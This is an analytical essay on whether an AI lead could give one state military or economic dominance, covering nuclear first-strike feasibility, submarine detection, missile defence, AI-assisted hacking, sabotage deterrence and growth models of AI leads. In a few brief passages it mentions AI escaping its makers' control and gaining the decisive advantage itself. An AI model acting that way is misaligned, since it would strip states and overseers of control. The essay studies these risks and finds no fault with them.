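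### The argument in four premises

The case that an AI lead could bring military dominance runs as follows:

1. A lead in AI produces a large lead in military technology.
2. That lead can disable an opponent's forces, including its second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first attack.
3. It arrives before rivals can copy or counter it.
4. The leader knows that it has the advantage and is willing to use it.
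5. Therefore the leader can dominate the others.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They point out that it also assumes a state can keep control of AI far more capable than people. If it can't, the AI might gain the decisive advantage.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that AI could quickly open a technological gap similar to the coalition's lead over Iraq in the 1991 war, which he puts at perhaps 20 or 30 years. If AI makes a leader's research s times as fast, a lead of L years equals s × L years of progress at the old rate. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has AI research running about fifty times as fast by the autumn of 2027. At that speed, a six-month lead equals 25 years of progress at the old rate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt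 and Wang, compares a state that alone had superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

However, the fiftyfold figure applies to AI research. Building and testing would slow a new weapon, just as they would slow a network for finding submarines. The conquistadors are also a poor precedent, because Cortés had thousands of local allies and smallpox weakened his opponents.

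In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, because so much of that cost is office work. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, overheads for 21 to 22 per cent, and production for the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made all the research, development and overheads free but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall to between about a third and a half of today's level.

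A tenfold saving would require much cheaper production as well. Pimpale thinks this is likely, since some production work is also desk work and suppliers' prices include their own research. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But much of the difference pays for testing, which still requires an engineer to put the device on a vibrating table and in a vacuum chamber. A twofold or threefold saving looks well supported, but a tenfold one depends on how much of this physical work AI can replace.

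### Unpredictable opponents and prepared defences

Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that better weapons and better decisions would make victory easy. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two roads properly and chooses by tossing a coin. An attacker that has to choose its road in advance will meet the main defence half the time, however intelligent it is. Even brilliant plans are usually gambles. Germany defeated France in 1940 by sending its main force through the Ardennes while the Allies moved into Belgium and the Netherlands, but French and British generals could have cut that force off if they had understood the plan sooner. AI might find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail.

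Choosing at random where to send its forces protects a defender only until those forces move. An attacker that watches every road with drones does not have to predict the choice, because it can see where the forces are going and change direction. Superhuman surveillance and speed may therefore matter more than superhuman strategy.

On speed, Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides answered drones with jamming and with simple netting. Any system that gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, and firepower between modern armies is so heavy that few systems last long. An AI-run army would constantly need new equipment. If factories deliver F drones a day and the army loses a fraction d of its drones each day, the force settles at

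N = F / d

In a hypothetical example, an army receives 5,000 drones a day and loses 10 per cent of its stock daily, so the stock levels off at 50,000. If the enemy finds a countermeasure that raises daily losses to 25 per cent, the stock would eventually fall to 20,000. Factory output may therefore limit an army even if its software is superb.

Prepared defences are also hard to break through. Troops spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, so attackers take heavy losses even on the easiest route. Weisiger expects AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even stronger. He accepts that the gap between advanced armies and unprepared ones would grow, so a weak state without nuclear weapons can take little reassurance from his argument. Ukraine and Russia have also had time to respond to each other's inventions, so their war does not show what would happen if an AI leader produced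 new weapons faster than its opponent could devise countermeasures.

### Submarines, mobile launchers and missile defence

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to the second premise. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. North Korea has a population 7 per cent the size of America's and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the issue can win even with the weaker army.

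A state could escape this position by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons, cutting the communications that carry launch orders, or shooting down whatever the rival launches. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have worked on technology and national security, discussed these options in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they have collided with one another. In the optimistic case, AI could find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. Pimpale suggests satellites that use radar to detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface, satellites with lasers that can reach submarines up to 200 metres deep, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find. In *Artificial Intelligence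 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes a simpler possibility, placing sensors in narrow passages such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

Each method has limits. The wakes show only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. Horowitz doubts that small underwater drones could have enough power and communications to track submarines continuously. A country can also protect its submarines by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. One of Fearon's colleagues suggests that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

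An attacker also has to find every submarine at once. If ten are at sea and it has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, independently of the others, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of sinking them all. At 99 per cent each, that chance rises to 90 per cent. A single survivor might carry 200 warheads. Britain would be more vulnerable than the United States, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines and it normally has only one submarine on patrol. AI could therefore endanger a small deterrent long before a large one.

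Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under netting. These launchers are easy to destroy if the attacker knows where they are. Pimpale thinks the radar satellites could find them, but Horowitz points out that a launcher can move between the sighting and the strike. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Pimpale notes that low-flying missiles from a nearby submarine could arrive in ten minutes, which would shrink the area to about 140 square kilometres. A few nuclear warheads might cover that. Mobile launchers look more exposed to AI than submarines do, though an attacker would still have to track them all at once and tell them from decoys.

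Missile defence could make up for an imperfect strike. Suppose an attack destroys 95 per cent of a rival's 600 warheads and the rival launches the remaining 30. If the defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, the chance that none gets through is about 21 per cent. If it has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, that figure rises to about 74 per cent.

Cost has been the main problem for missile defense. Pimpale supposes that a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can afford to add missiles faster than the defender can add interceptors. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the two costs equal. He prefers a system of tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, but satellites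 in low orbit keep moving, so only a few would be in range of a launch site at any moment.

A rival could also avoid the interceptors. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, large numbers of decoys, and small nuclear devices that agents smuggle into the attacker's cities the way drugs are smuggled now. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon's objection is strong against a complete defence, but a partial defence would still improve the odds for a state that struck first.

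### What AI-assisted hackers did in 2026

Cutting launch communications is mostly a task for hackers, and hackers already use AI in real attacks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools that security teams use to test their own systems with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attacks disabled some services and breached some systems.

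The attackers rapidly tried mostly weak passwords and badly protected connections, and used no new vulnerabilities. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the NCSC's warning that attackers can now find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. Basic security still works, and the NCSC thinks it matters more than before. In its annual report, also from November, the NCSC expects AI attacks on critical British infrastructure by 2028, but thinks states and criminals will use AI more to scale up existing techniques than to find new flaws (Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*). A week earlier, though, governments and companies were rushing to repair two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI's help in a programming language used by 70 per cent of websites.

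Defenders have AI too, but they cannot use it as freely. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that automated defence may fall behind because defenders have to avoid breaking their own systems, while attackers do not care if they break them. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* attributes November's outages at Microsoft, banks and American air traffic control mainly to updates that agencies and companies rushed out to keep ahead of AI threats.

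All this is good evidence that AI helps attackers do more damage to careless organisations, but weak evidence about whether it could help a state disarm a nuclear power. The attackers mostly had cheap models, so their attacks reveal little about what a state could do with the best private one, and a state that had secretly entered a rival's command network would not appear in the NCSC's figures. On the other hand, launch systems are better protected than websites with weak passwords. Weisiger and Fearon both stress air gaps, the physical separation of a system from outside networks. TechRadar reports that AI-assisted hackers breached the CIA and other American intelligence agencies in 2026 but did not reach the most critical information.

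Even a successful attack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily. Fearon reasons that the attacker would have to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the government before engineers restored the link. Pimpale agrees that hacking early-warning systems outright is unlikely, but thinks that AI that can find software flaws, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, might delay or confuse them. A ten-minute delay would be extremely valuable if missiles were already in the air, though worthless in a trade war.

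### Whether rivals would have time to respond

Those who expect dominance have a good argument for the third premise, which is about timing, because nuclear forces change slowly. Work on the first Columbia-class submarine, for example, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a country building at this pace might be unable to stay ahead of an adversary whose science AI has accelerated. It also leaves open whether any credible changes to existing systems would protect them against weaknesses that AI finds.

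But the attacker would need time too. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its own radar constellation in 2028. Rivals would see thousands of satellites and interceptors going into orbit, and they could respond long before the network was complete. They could send launchers out of their bases, hide warheads, add decoys, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors indicate an attack. These measures are cruder than building new submarines, but quicker. Rivals might also copy the leader's AI through espionage.

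A cyber weapon or a new way of analysing old sensor data would give much less notice. Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself within months, could change the calculation on nuclear deterrence. This premise therefore looks weakest for the large construction projects that Pimpale describes and strongest for advances that need only software.

### Knowing that it would work

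Nobody can fully rehearse a first strike on a nuclear power. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned on the first attempt, against an enemy trying to deceive them. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty.

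Rodriguez, the interviewer, summarises the guests' view that a 95 per cent effective first strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. The figure could mean that the strike reliably destroys 95 per cent of the warheads, which makes retaliation almost certain. It could also mean that the strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of them, which leaves one chance in twenty of losing cities.

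*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the second case. Let π be the probability that a first strike succeeds completely, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the fixed cost of trying. The strike is worth attempting only if victory is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, then V is 102 when π is 0.5 and about 6.3 when π is 0.95. Even at 0.95, victory would have to be worth about 6.3 per cent of the damage that retaliation would do. Few disputes are worth that much when the damage is the loss of several large cities. Survival might be worth that much, so a leader who expected to be attacked anyway could accept the risk.

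A state with a military advantage may not use it. Winter-Levy recalls that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. The United States never used that advantage to attempt a disarming strike. Bostrom listed several reasons people with a decisive advantage might not use it, including uncertainty, difficulty agreeing among themselves, and the costs of a takeover.

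Pimpale thinks technology could weaken one of the restraints. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, and he suggests a strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than the millions that older plans would have killed. He also argues that a state able to disarm its rivals could get what it wants by threats alone. But proving that the capability was real would help the rivals counter it, as with a secret software flaw.

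### Striking first out of fear

Rivals may act on a threat that does not exist. American leaders prepared for hundreds of Soviet missiles in 1960 because they believed in a "missile gap" that favored the Soviet Union. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, two sides could also both expect to win the same war.

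Horowitz argues that how much risk a state takes with AI will depend largely on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state can leave people in charge of its nuclear forces, while a frightened one may automate warning or launch so that it can respond before it loses the ability to. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was an error. A state that replaced officers like him with software to save a few minutes would be safer from a surprise attack but more likely to start a war by mistake.

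The weaker side might also attack the leader's AI programme before it produces a decisive advantage. Let a be the probability that the leader will get such an advantage, b the probability that it would use it to destroy the weaker state's independence, and V what that independence is worth. If an attack removes a share r of the danger and costs C, including the likely retaliation, it is worthwhile when

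r × a × b × V > C

In an illustrative case, V = 100, C = 10, r = 0.5 and b = 0.4. If progress is gradual, the weaker side may put a at 0.1 because it expects to copy or counter each advance. The left side is then 2, which is less than C, so the weaker side has no reason to attack. If progress is abrupt and a rises to 0.7, the left side is 14 and an attack looks worthwhile. Because a and b are beliefs, an attack may look worthwhile even if the leader is not about to gain such an advantage.

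*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, whoever reaches AGI first dominates completely and the loser has no second strike, so waiting makes neither side safer, unlike in a nuclear standoff. But the model assumes the second premise, the one most in doubt, so it is best read as an account of what leaders would do if they accepted that premise.

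Contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is haste, because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a state that thinks it is close to a decisive advantage has a strong incentive to keep its work secret.

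Karl Mueller, another contributor, notes that China might not want to attack. It could let American laboratories make the discoveries, steal what it can and try to apply the results better. If it did, destroying those laboratories would be self-defeating. This fits the evidence that applying AI is often harder than inventing it.

### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a deterrence arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none makes the bid. Rivals would begin with spying and covert interference, could move on to cyberattacks, and as a last resort could bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already close to this situation.

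The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power retaliates after an attack everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to act on its suspicion of what a rival is about to build. That suspicion is hard to confirm because much of the relevant work happens inside data centres that also serve ordinary customers. If rivals wait for clear evidence, they may be too late. Pimpale includes sabotage among the weaker side's options but says it will work only before the leader has trained sufficiently capable systems.

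Mueller's analysis suggests a further weakness. A state can often deny a cyberattack or sabotage, which makes it hard for the victim to threaten punishment. Such attacks may also be so cheap that they are worth trying even when they will probably fail. The likely result is constant low-level sabotage, with neither side sure which incidents were accidents and which were attacks.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion using game theory. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. The rivalry becomes less stable when he adds weapons that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible when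 he includes shared dangers, such as misuse and AI that escapes its makers' control. MAIM may therefore slow a race, but its supporters have yet to show that it would do so without starting the war they want to prevent.

### Promising not to use it

Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could reduce b, the rival's fear of what the leader would do with a decisive advantage. In the example above, halving b from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the left side from 14 to 7, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Under this strategy, which they call restraint, the United States would show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. Researchers at RAND and CSIS made related proposals in 2026.

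Such a promise is hard to make believable. A government could publicly promise to respect other states' sovereignty, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. But an aggressive government would make the same promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it. The penalty for breaking the promise has to exceed the gain, and the gain from world domination is enormous. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A fine that looks huge today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

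The other difficulty is that governments change. A rival may trust the current president and still fear the next one, or fear how overwhelming power would change the current one. The promise would also have to cover private companies, because rivals may not distinguish them from the state. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American national power.

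Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to destroy another state's independence. The options include rules that require a model to respect sovereignty, hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities, and internal controls on who may use it. Some of the stronger mechanisms depend on technology that does not exist. The United States set a precedent for giving up an advantage to make war less likely when, at some points in the Cold War, it designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

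Rivals would need complete reassurance only if they were certain that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was about to get it, and that it wanted to use it against them. A government that assigned those three claims probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 would put the danger at 6 per cent, and modest reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking. Rivals that expect to catch up within a few years may also need to trust the United States only until then.

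## Whether an AI lead could give one state economic dominance

A state could also become dominant without threatening anyone, if its economy grew until it produced almost everything the world makes. Tom Davidson argues that this could happen in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. His conclusions are tentative, and he sets aside the chance that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

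### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two of them grow at the same rate, their relative sizes never change, and an economy eight times as large as another will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change if AGI can do physical as well as mental work. A country could then spend its income on robots and chips that do the work of people. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would keep getting faster. (He notes that most economists do not expect this.) His graphs use the equation

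Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is GDP at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. An economy on this path grows at a rate of k × Y, so if it is twice as large it grows twice as fast.

Suppose country A starts with a GDP of $30 trillion, country B starts with $20 trillion, and k is 0.001 when GDP is in trillions. A then initially grows at 3 per cent a year and B at 2 per cent.

| Year | A's GDP ($ trillion) | B's GDP ($ trillion) | A's GDP divided by B's |
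|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

Four months later the equation gives A an infinite GDP, so the equation must fail before then. But A does not need infinite growth to leave B far behind. B stays about 17 years behind A on the same path, and the ratio of A's GDP to B's rises because the factor by which A grows in 17 years keeps increasing.

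The size of A's advantage therefore depends on how fast growth becomes. At 2.5 per cent a year, a 17-year lead makes A about 1.5 times as large as B. At 13 per cent it makes A eight times as large, and at 30 per cent nearly 90 times. Estimates from economists and AI forecasters span this range. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models growth in which AI automates both production and research. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, American growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, though not until around 2060. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) puts the paper's fastest scenario at 13 per cent growth in 2040, but forecasts at least 30 per cent because it expects automation to come sooner.

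### Trade, chips and copying

Davidson's equation treats each country as a closed economy. He argues that countries that trade freely grow as a single unit, so growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it, since they produce the remaining three-quarters. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

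Davidson thinks the United States could come to dominate the world economy through its lead in AI. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold, from 1 to 8 per cent. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would be 8 to 3, and the United States would produce just over 70 per cent of world output. The same calculation raises China's share from a fifth to two-thirds. This is a weak basis for a forecast, since Britain took four centuries and still ended with less than a tenth of the world economy. A small country can multiply its share by dominating a few export industries, but a country that already produces a quarter of the world's output would have to outproduce everyone else in nearly everything.

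Economic dominance looks easier for a bloc than for a single state. Davidson adds up the shares of world output held by the United States (25 per cent), the European Union (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5) and finds that together they already have more than half. The total is 50.5 per cent, so losing even Australia would put the bloc below half.

No country can make everything that growth requires. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a United States that stopped trading would have to work out how to build them. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, and an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about 19 months. Under his equation the recovery would take longer, because an economy cut to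 a third of its size also grows at a third of the speed. He thinks a gradual separation, in which the leader's growth slows but its output never falls, is more plausible. A leader able to stop trading might also use that ability to negotiate better terms of trade.

Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. China and Japan caught up quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technologies that others had invented. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks even a graph OpenAI published when it announced its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build. A rival can also train its own model on the output of a model it rents, or buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

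Ordinary business would spread the technology even if nobody stole it. Suppose American companies have AGI and German ones do not. Germany has factories, machines and skilled workers, and AI is most valuable when it can direct them, so American companies would compete to sell it there. German factories would then build the new robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany too. Each sale would make both parties richer, but it would also teach other countries how the technology works, and neither party would bear the resulting loss to the American lead. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid sales that American companies badly want to make.

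Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies are the likeliest to try, by extending their export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try. (He considers it possible, though less likely, that a single company could outgrow the world.)

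People who expect a small lead to be decisive can reply that rivals would copy the leader's products too slowly. If the leader's AI develops products a hundred times as fast as people could, foreign engineers may spend a year understanding a machine that became obsolete within a month. This is persuasive if those engineers work without AI. But if they have AI that is only slightly worse, or can rent the leader's, they can copy faster too, and they start from a finished product. The dispute is largely about what AI the followers could use while the leader is ahead.

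A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world could also later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal parties can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to prevent half its economy from breaking away. The second answer helps only a country that alone produces more than half of world output.

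Followers could still catch up once the leader's technology reached its limits. The leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody yet owns, such as the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If a state with 90 per cent of world output claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, its temporary lead would become permanent. Davidson leaves open whether a state with 60 per cent of world output could claim nearly all of that energy or only 60 per cent.

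### What nine months would be worth

The 17-year lead in the example comes from A's larger economy, whereas current leads in AI last months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. If two economies of equal size follow the same path and one is L years behind, the leader is larger by a factor of

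2^(L/D)

where D is the time it takes an economy to double. With growth at 3 per cent, nine months are worth about 2 per cent. Davidson estimates that factories and machines would take about a year to double soon after AGI arrived, which would make the leader about 70 per cent larger. For a nine-month lead to make it a hundred times larger, the economy would have to double about every six weeks. Davidson thinks doubling in weeks is plausible at the limits of technology, but a rival would have to stay nine months behind all the way there.

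Davidson argues that a short lead in AI is not enough for economic dominance unless growth becomes extraordinarily fast or the lead gets longer.

### Gaps that act on one another

The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models how an AI lead could grow. A decisive economic advantage is a self-reinforcing lead that grows until a rival can no longer restore the balance. The leader can then dominate, whether or not it wants to.

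The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Zero means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, 1.6 means five times and 4.6 means a hundred times. The income gap is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Δx is the gap in the quality of technology, Δz the gap in deployment (how much labour AI supplies across the economy) and Δκ the gap in ordinary capital per person. Capital's share of income, α, is 0.3. If investors respond quickly and capital costs the same in both economies, capital adjusts to match productivity, and the income gap is Δx + Δz. If investors respond slowly, the leader still pulls ahead but takes longer to benefit fully.

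The technology gap changes each year by

φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

The first term, φ, is a head start that fades after some months. The second is the effect of the gap on its own growth. The gap shrinks if λx is negative, because the follower copies the leader, and grows if λx is positive, because better AI helps the leader build better AI faster than the follower can copy it. The third term is learning from use, since a country that runs more AI learns more about how to improve it. The amount of learning depends on the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap, Δh, because only AI that is running contributes to it.

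The deployment gap changes by

ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Here ξ is another head start, ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages people to use it, and λz, which is always negative, represents followers' tendency to catch up in use. The last term slows the leader when it wants to deploy more AI than its chips, data centres and electricity can support.

Finally, the hardware gap changes by

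ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

A richer country can build more data centres, and μ measures how strongly extra income leads to extra hardware. The other two terms represent the leader's head start and the follower's catch-up.

### When the lead grows without self-improving AI

If λx is positive, the gaps always grow eventually. Sytsma's more original finding is that they can grow even when λx is negative and technology spreads to the follower.

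Suppose there is plenty of hardware. Each year the technology gap gains β·Δz from use and loses a share of itself to copying. The deployment gap gains ρ·Δx from better technology and loses a share of itself too. Both can grow together only if the two gains, multiplied, exceed the two losses, multiplied:

βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. In the report's example, β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. Because βρ (0.81) is greater than λxλz (0.04), the gaps grow, and in the long run they double about every year. The gaps are logarithmic, so each doubling squares the ratio, and a leader that was twice as rich becomes four times as rich and then sixteen times. In the report's "scaling wall" example, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and λx and λz are both −0.25. Here βρ (0.005) is less than λxλz (0.0625), so the gaps shrink, roughly halving every four years.

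When hardware is scarce, a country cannot use more AI just because it has better AI. The lead can still grow by another route, in which income pays for hardware, hardware allows more use, use improves technology and technology raises income. With fast investment, this happens when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In the flywheel example μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The gaps still grow, but they take about four and a half years to double. With chips scarce, the income gap would take about seven years to go from fivefold to a hundredfold, compared with a year and a half if chips were plentiful.

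### What 4,000 simulations can tell us

Since nobody knows most of these numbers, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, over 20 years each. These are the shares of runs, in per cent, that converged or reached a hundredfold income gap:

| Length of head start | Converged, fast investment | Converged, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
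|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 23.6 | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 22.2 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 20.2 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

To open a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. The remaining runs, between 16 and 38 per cent, were diverging but had not reached that gap. In those runs the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, which few people would call decisive.

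Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 96 per cent of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel drove two. Most of the random draws satisfy the flywheel condition, since βρ averages 0.25 while λxλz averages about 0.03 when λx is negative. But a leader that deploys so much AI soon runs short of hardware, and then the slower route takes over. Sytsma's summary for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI progress and 14.5 without.

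The simulation draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Of that range, 62.5 per cent is above zero, and every run with a positive λx is unstable, so most of the divergence results from the choice of range. If Sytsma had drawn λx from −0.50 to 0.30, most runs would have begun with technology spreading to the follower. The table therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that a decisive advantage has about an even chance.

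The results are more useful when split by the sign of λx. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive value, and 1,942 of them, nearly four in five, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative value, more than half converged and only 82 (5 or 6 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that λx is positive would therefore put the overall chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in the simulation. That estimate still depends on the ranges used for the other parameters, and Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for β or ρ, which range from 0 to 1.

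The upper limit for λx is also shaky. Sytsma starts from an estimate that improvements in AI software are equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. If automated research made this four times as fast for the leader alone, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying, which leaves about 0.5. That figure is the amount the gap would widen in a year, but the model uses it as the widening per unit of existing gap. The leader's progress therefore accelerates as it pulls ahead, and Sytsma's calculation gives no basis for this. The estimate also depends on only the leader automating its AI research, though a follower nine months behind might do so nine months later.

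The model also assumes that the leader never starts behind in technology, deployment or hardware, so the simulations leave out the case in which the United States has the better models while China uses AI more widely. It has the follower copy at a constant rate, however far behind it falls. Sytsma notes that if copying intensified as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but finite, rather than growing without limit.

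A different model can reverse the result. In the simulation in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States keeps a stable lead over China while AI serves as a tool for workers. When AI agents produce on their own, growth depends mainly on how many agents each country has and how capable they are. China then narrows the gap because it adds agents quickly, and under some conditions it overtakes the United States. In Sytsma's model, the leader pulls away because its lead raises its own growth.

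### Denial and containment

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", it slows the leader's research, makes its hardware shortages worse and weakens its reinvestment. In practice this would mean controls on advanced chips and on the supplies needed for data centres. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The policies start at the fivefold gap and stay in force. These are the shares of hundredfold gaps, in per cent, that they prevented:

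| Policy | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Medium denial | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Strong denial | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Weak containment | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Medium containment | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Strong containment | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Much of the contrast comes from how Sytsma defines the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. If λx is 0.3, it falls to 0.24 and the lead still reinforces itself. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would do far better, but nobody knows whether any real policy could do that. The figure of 92.8 per cent comes from only about 80 runs.

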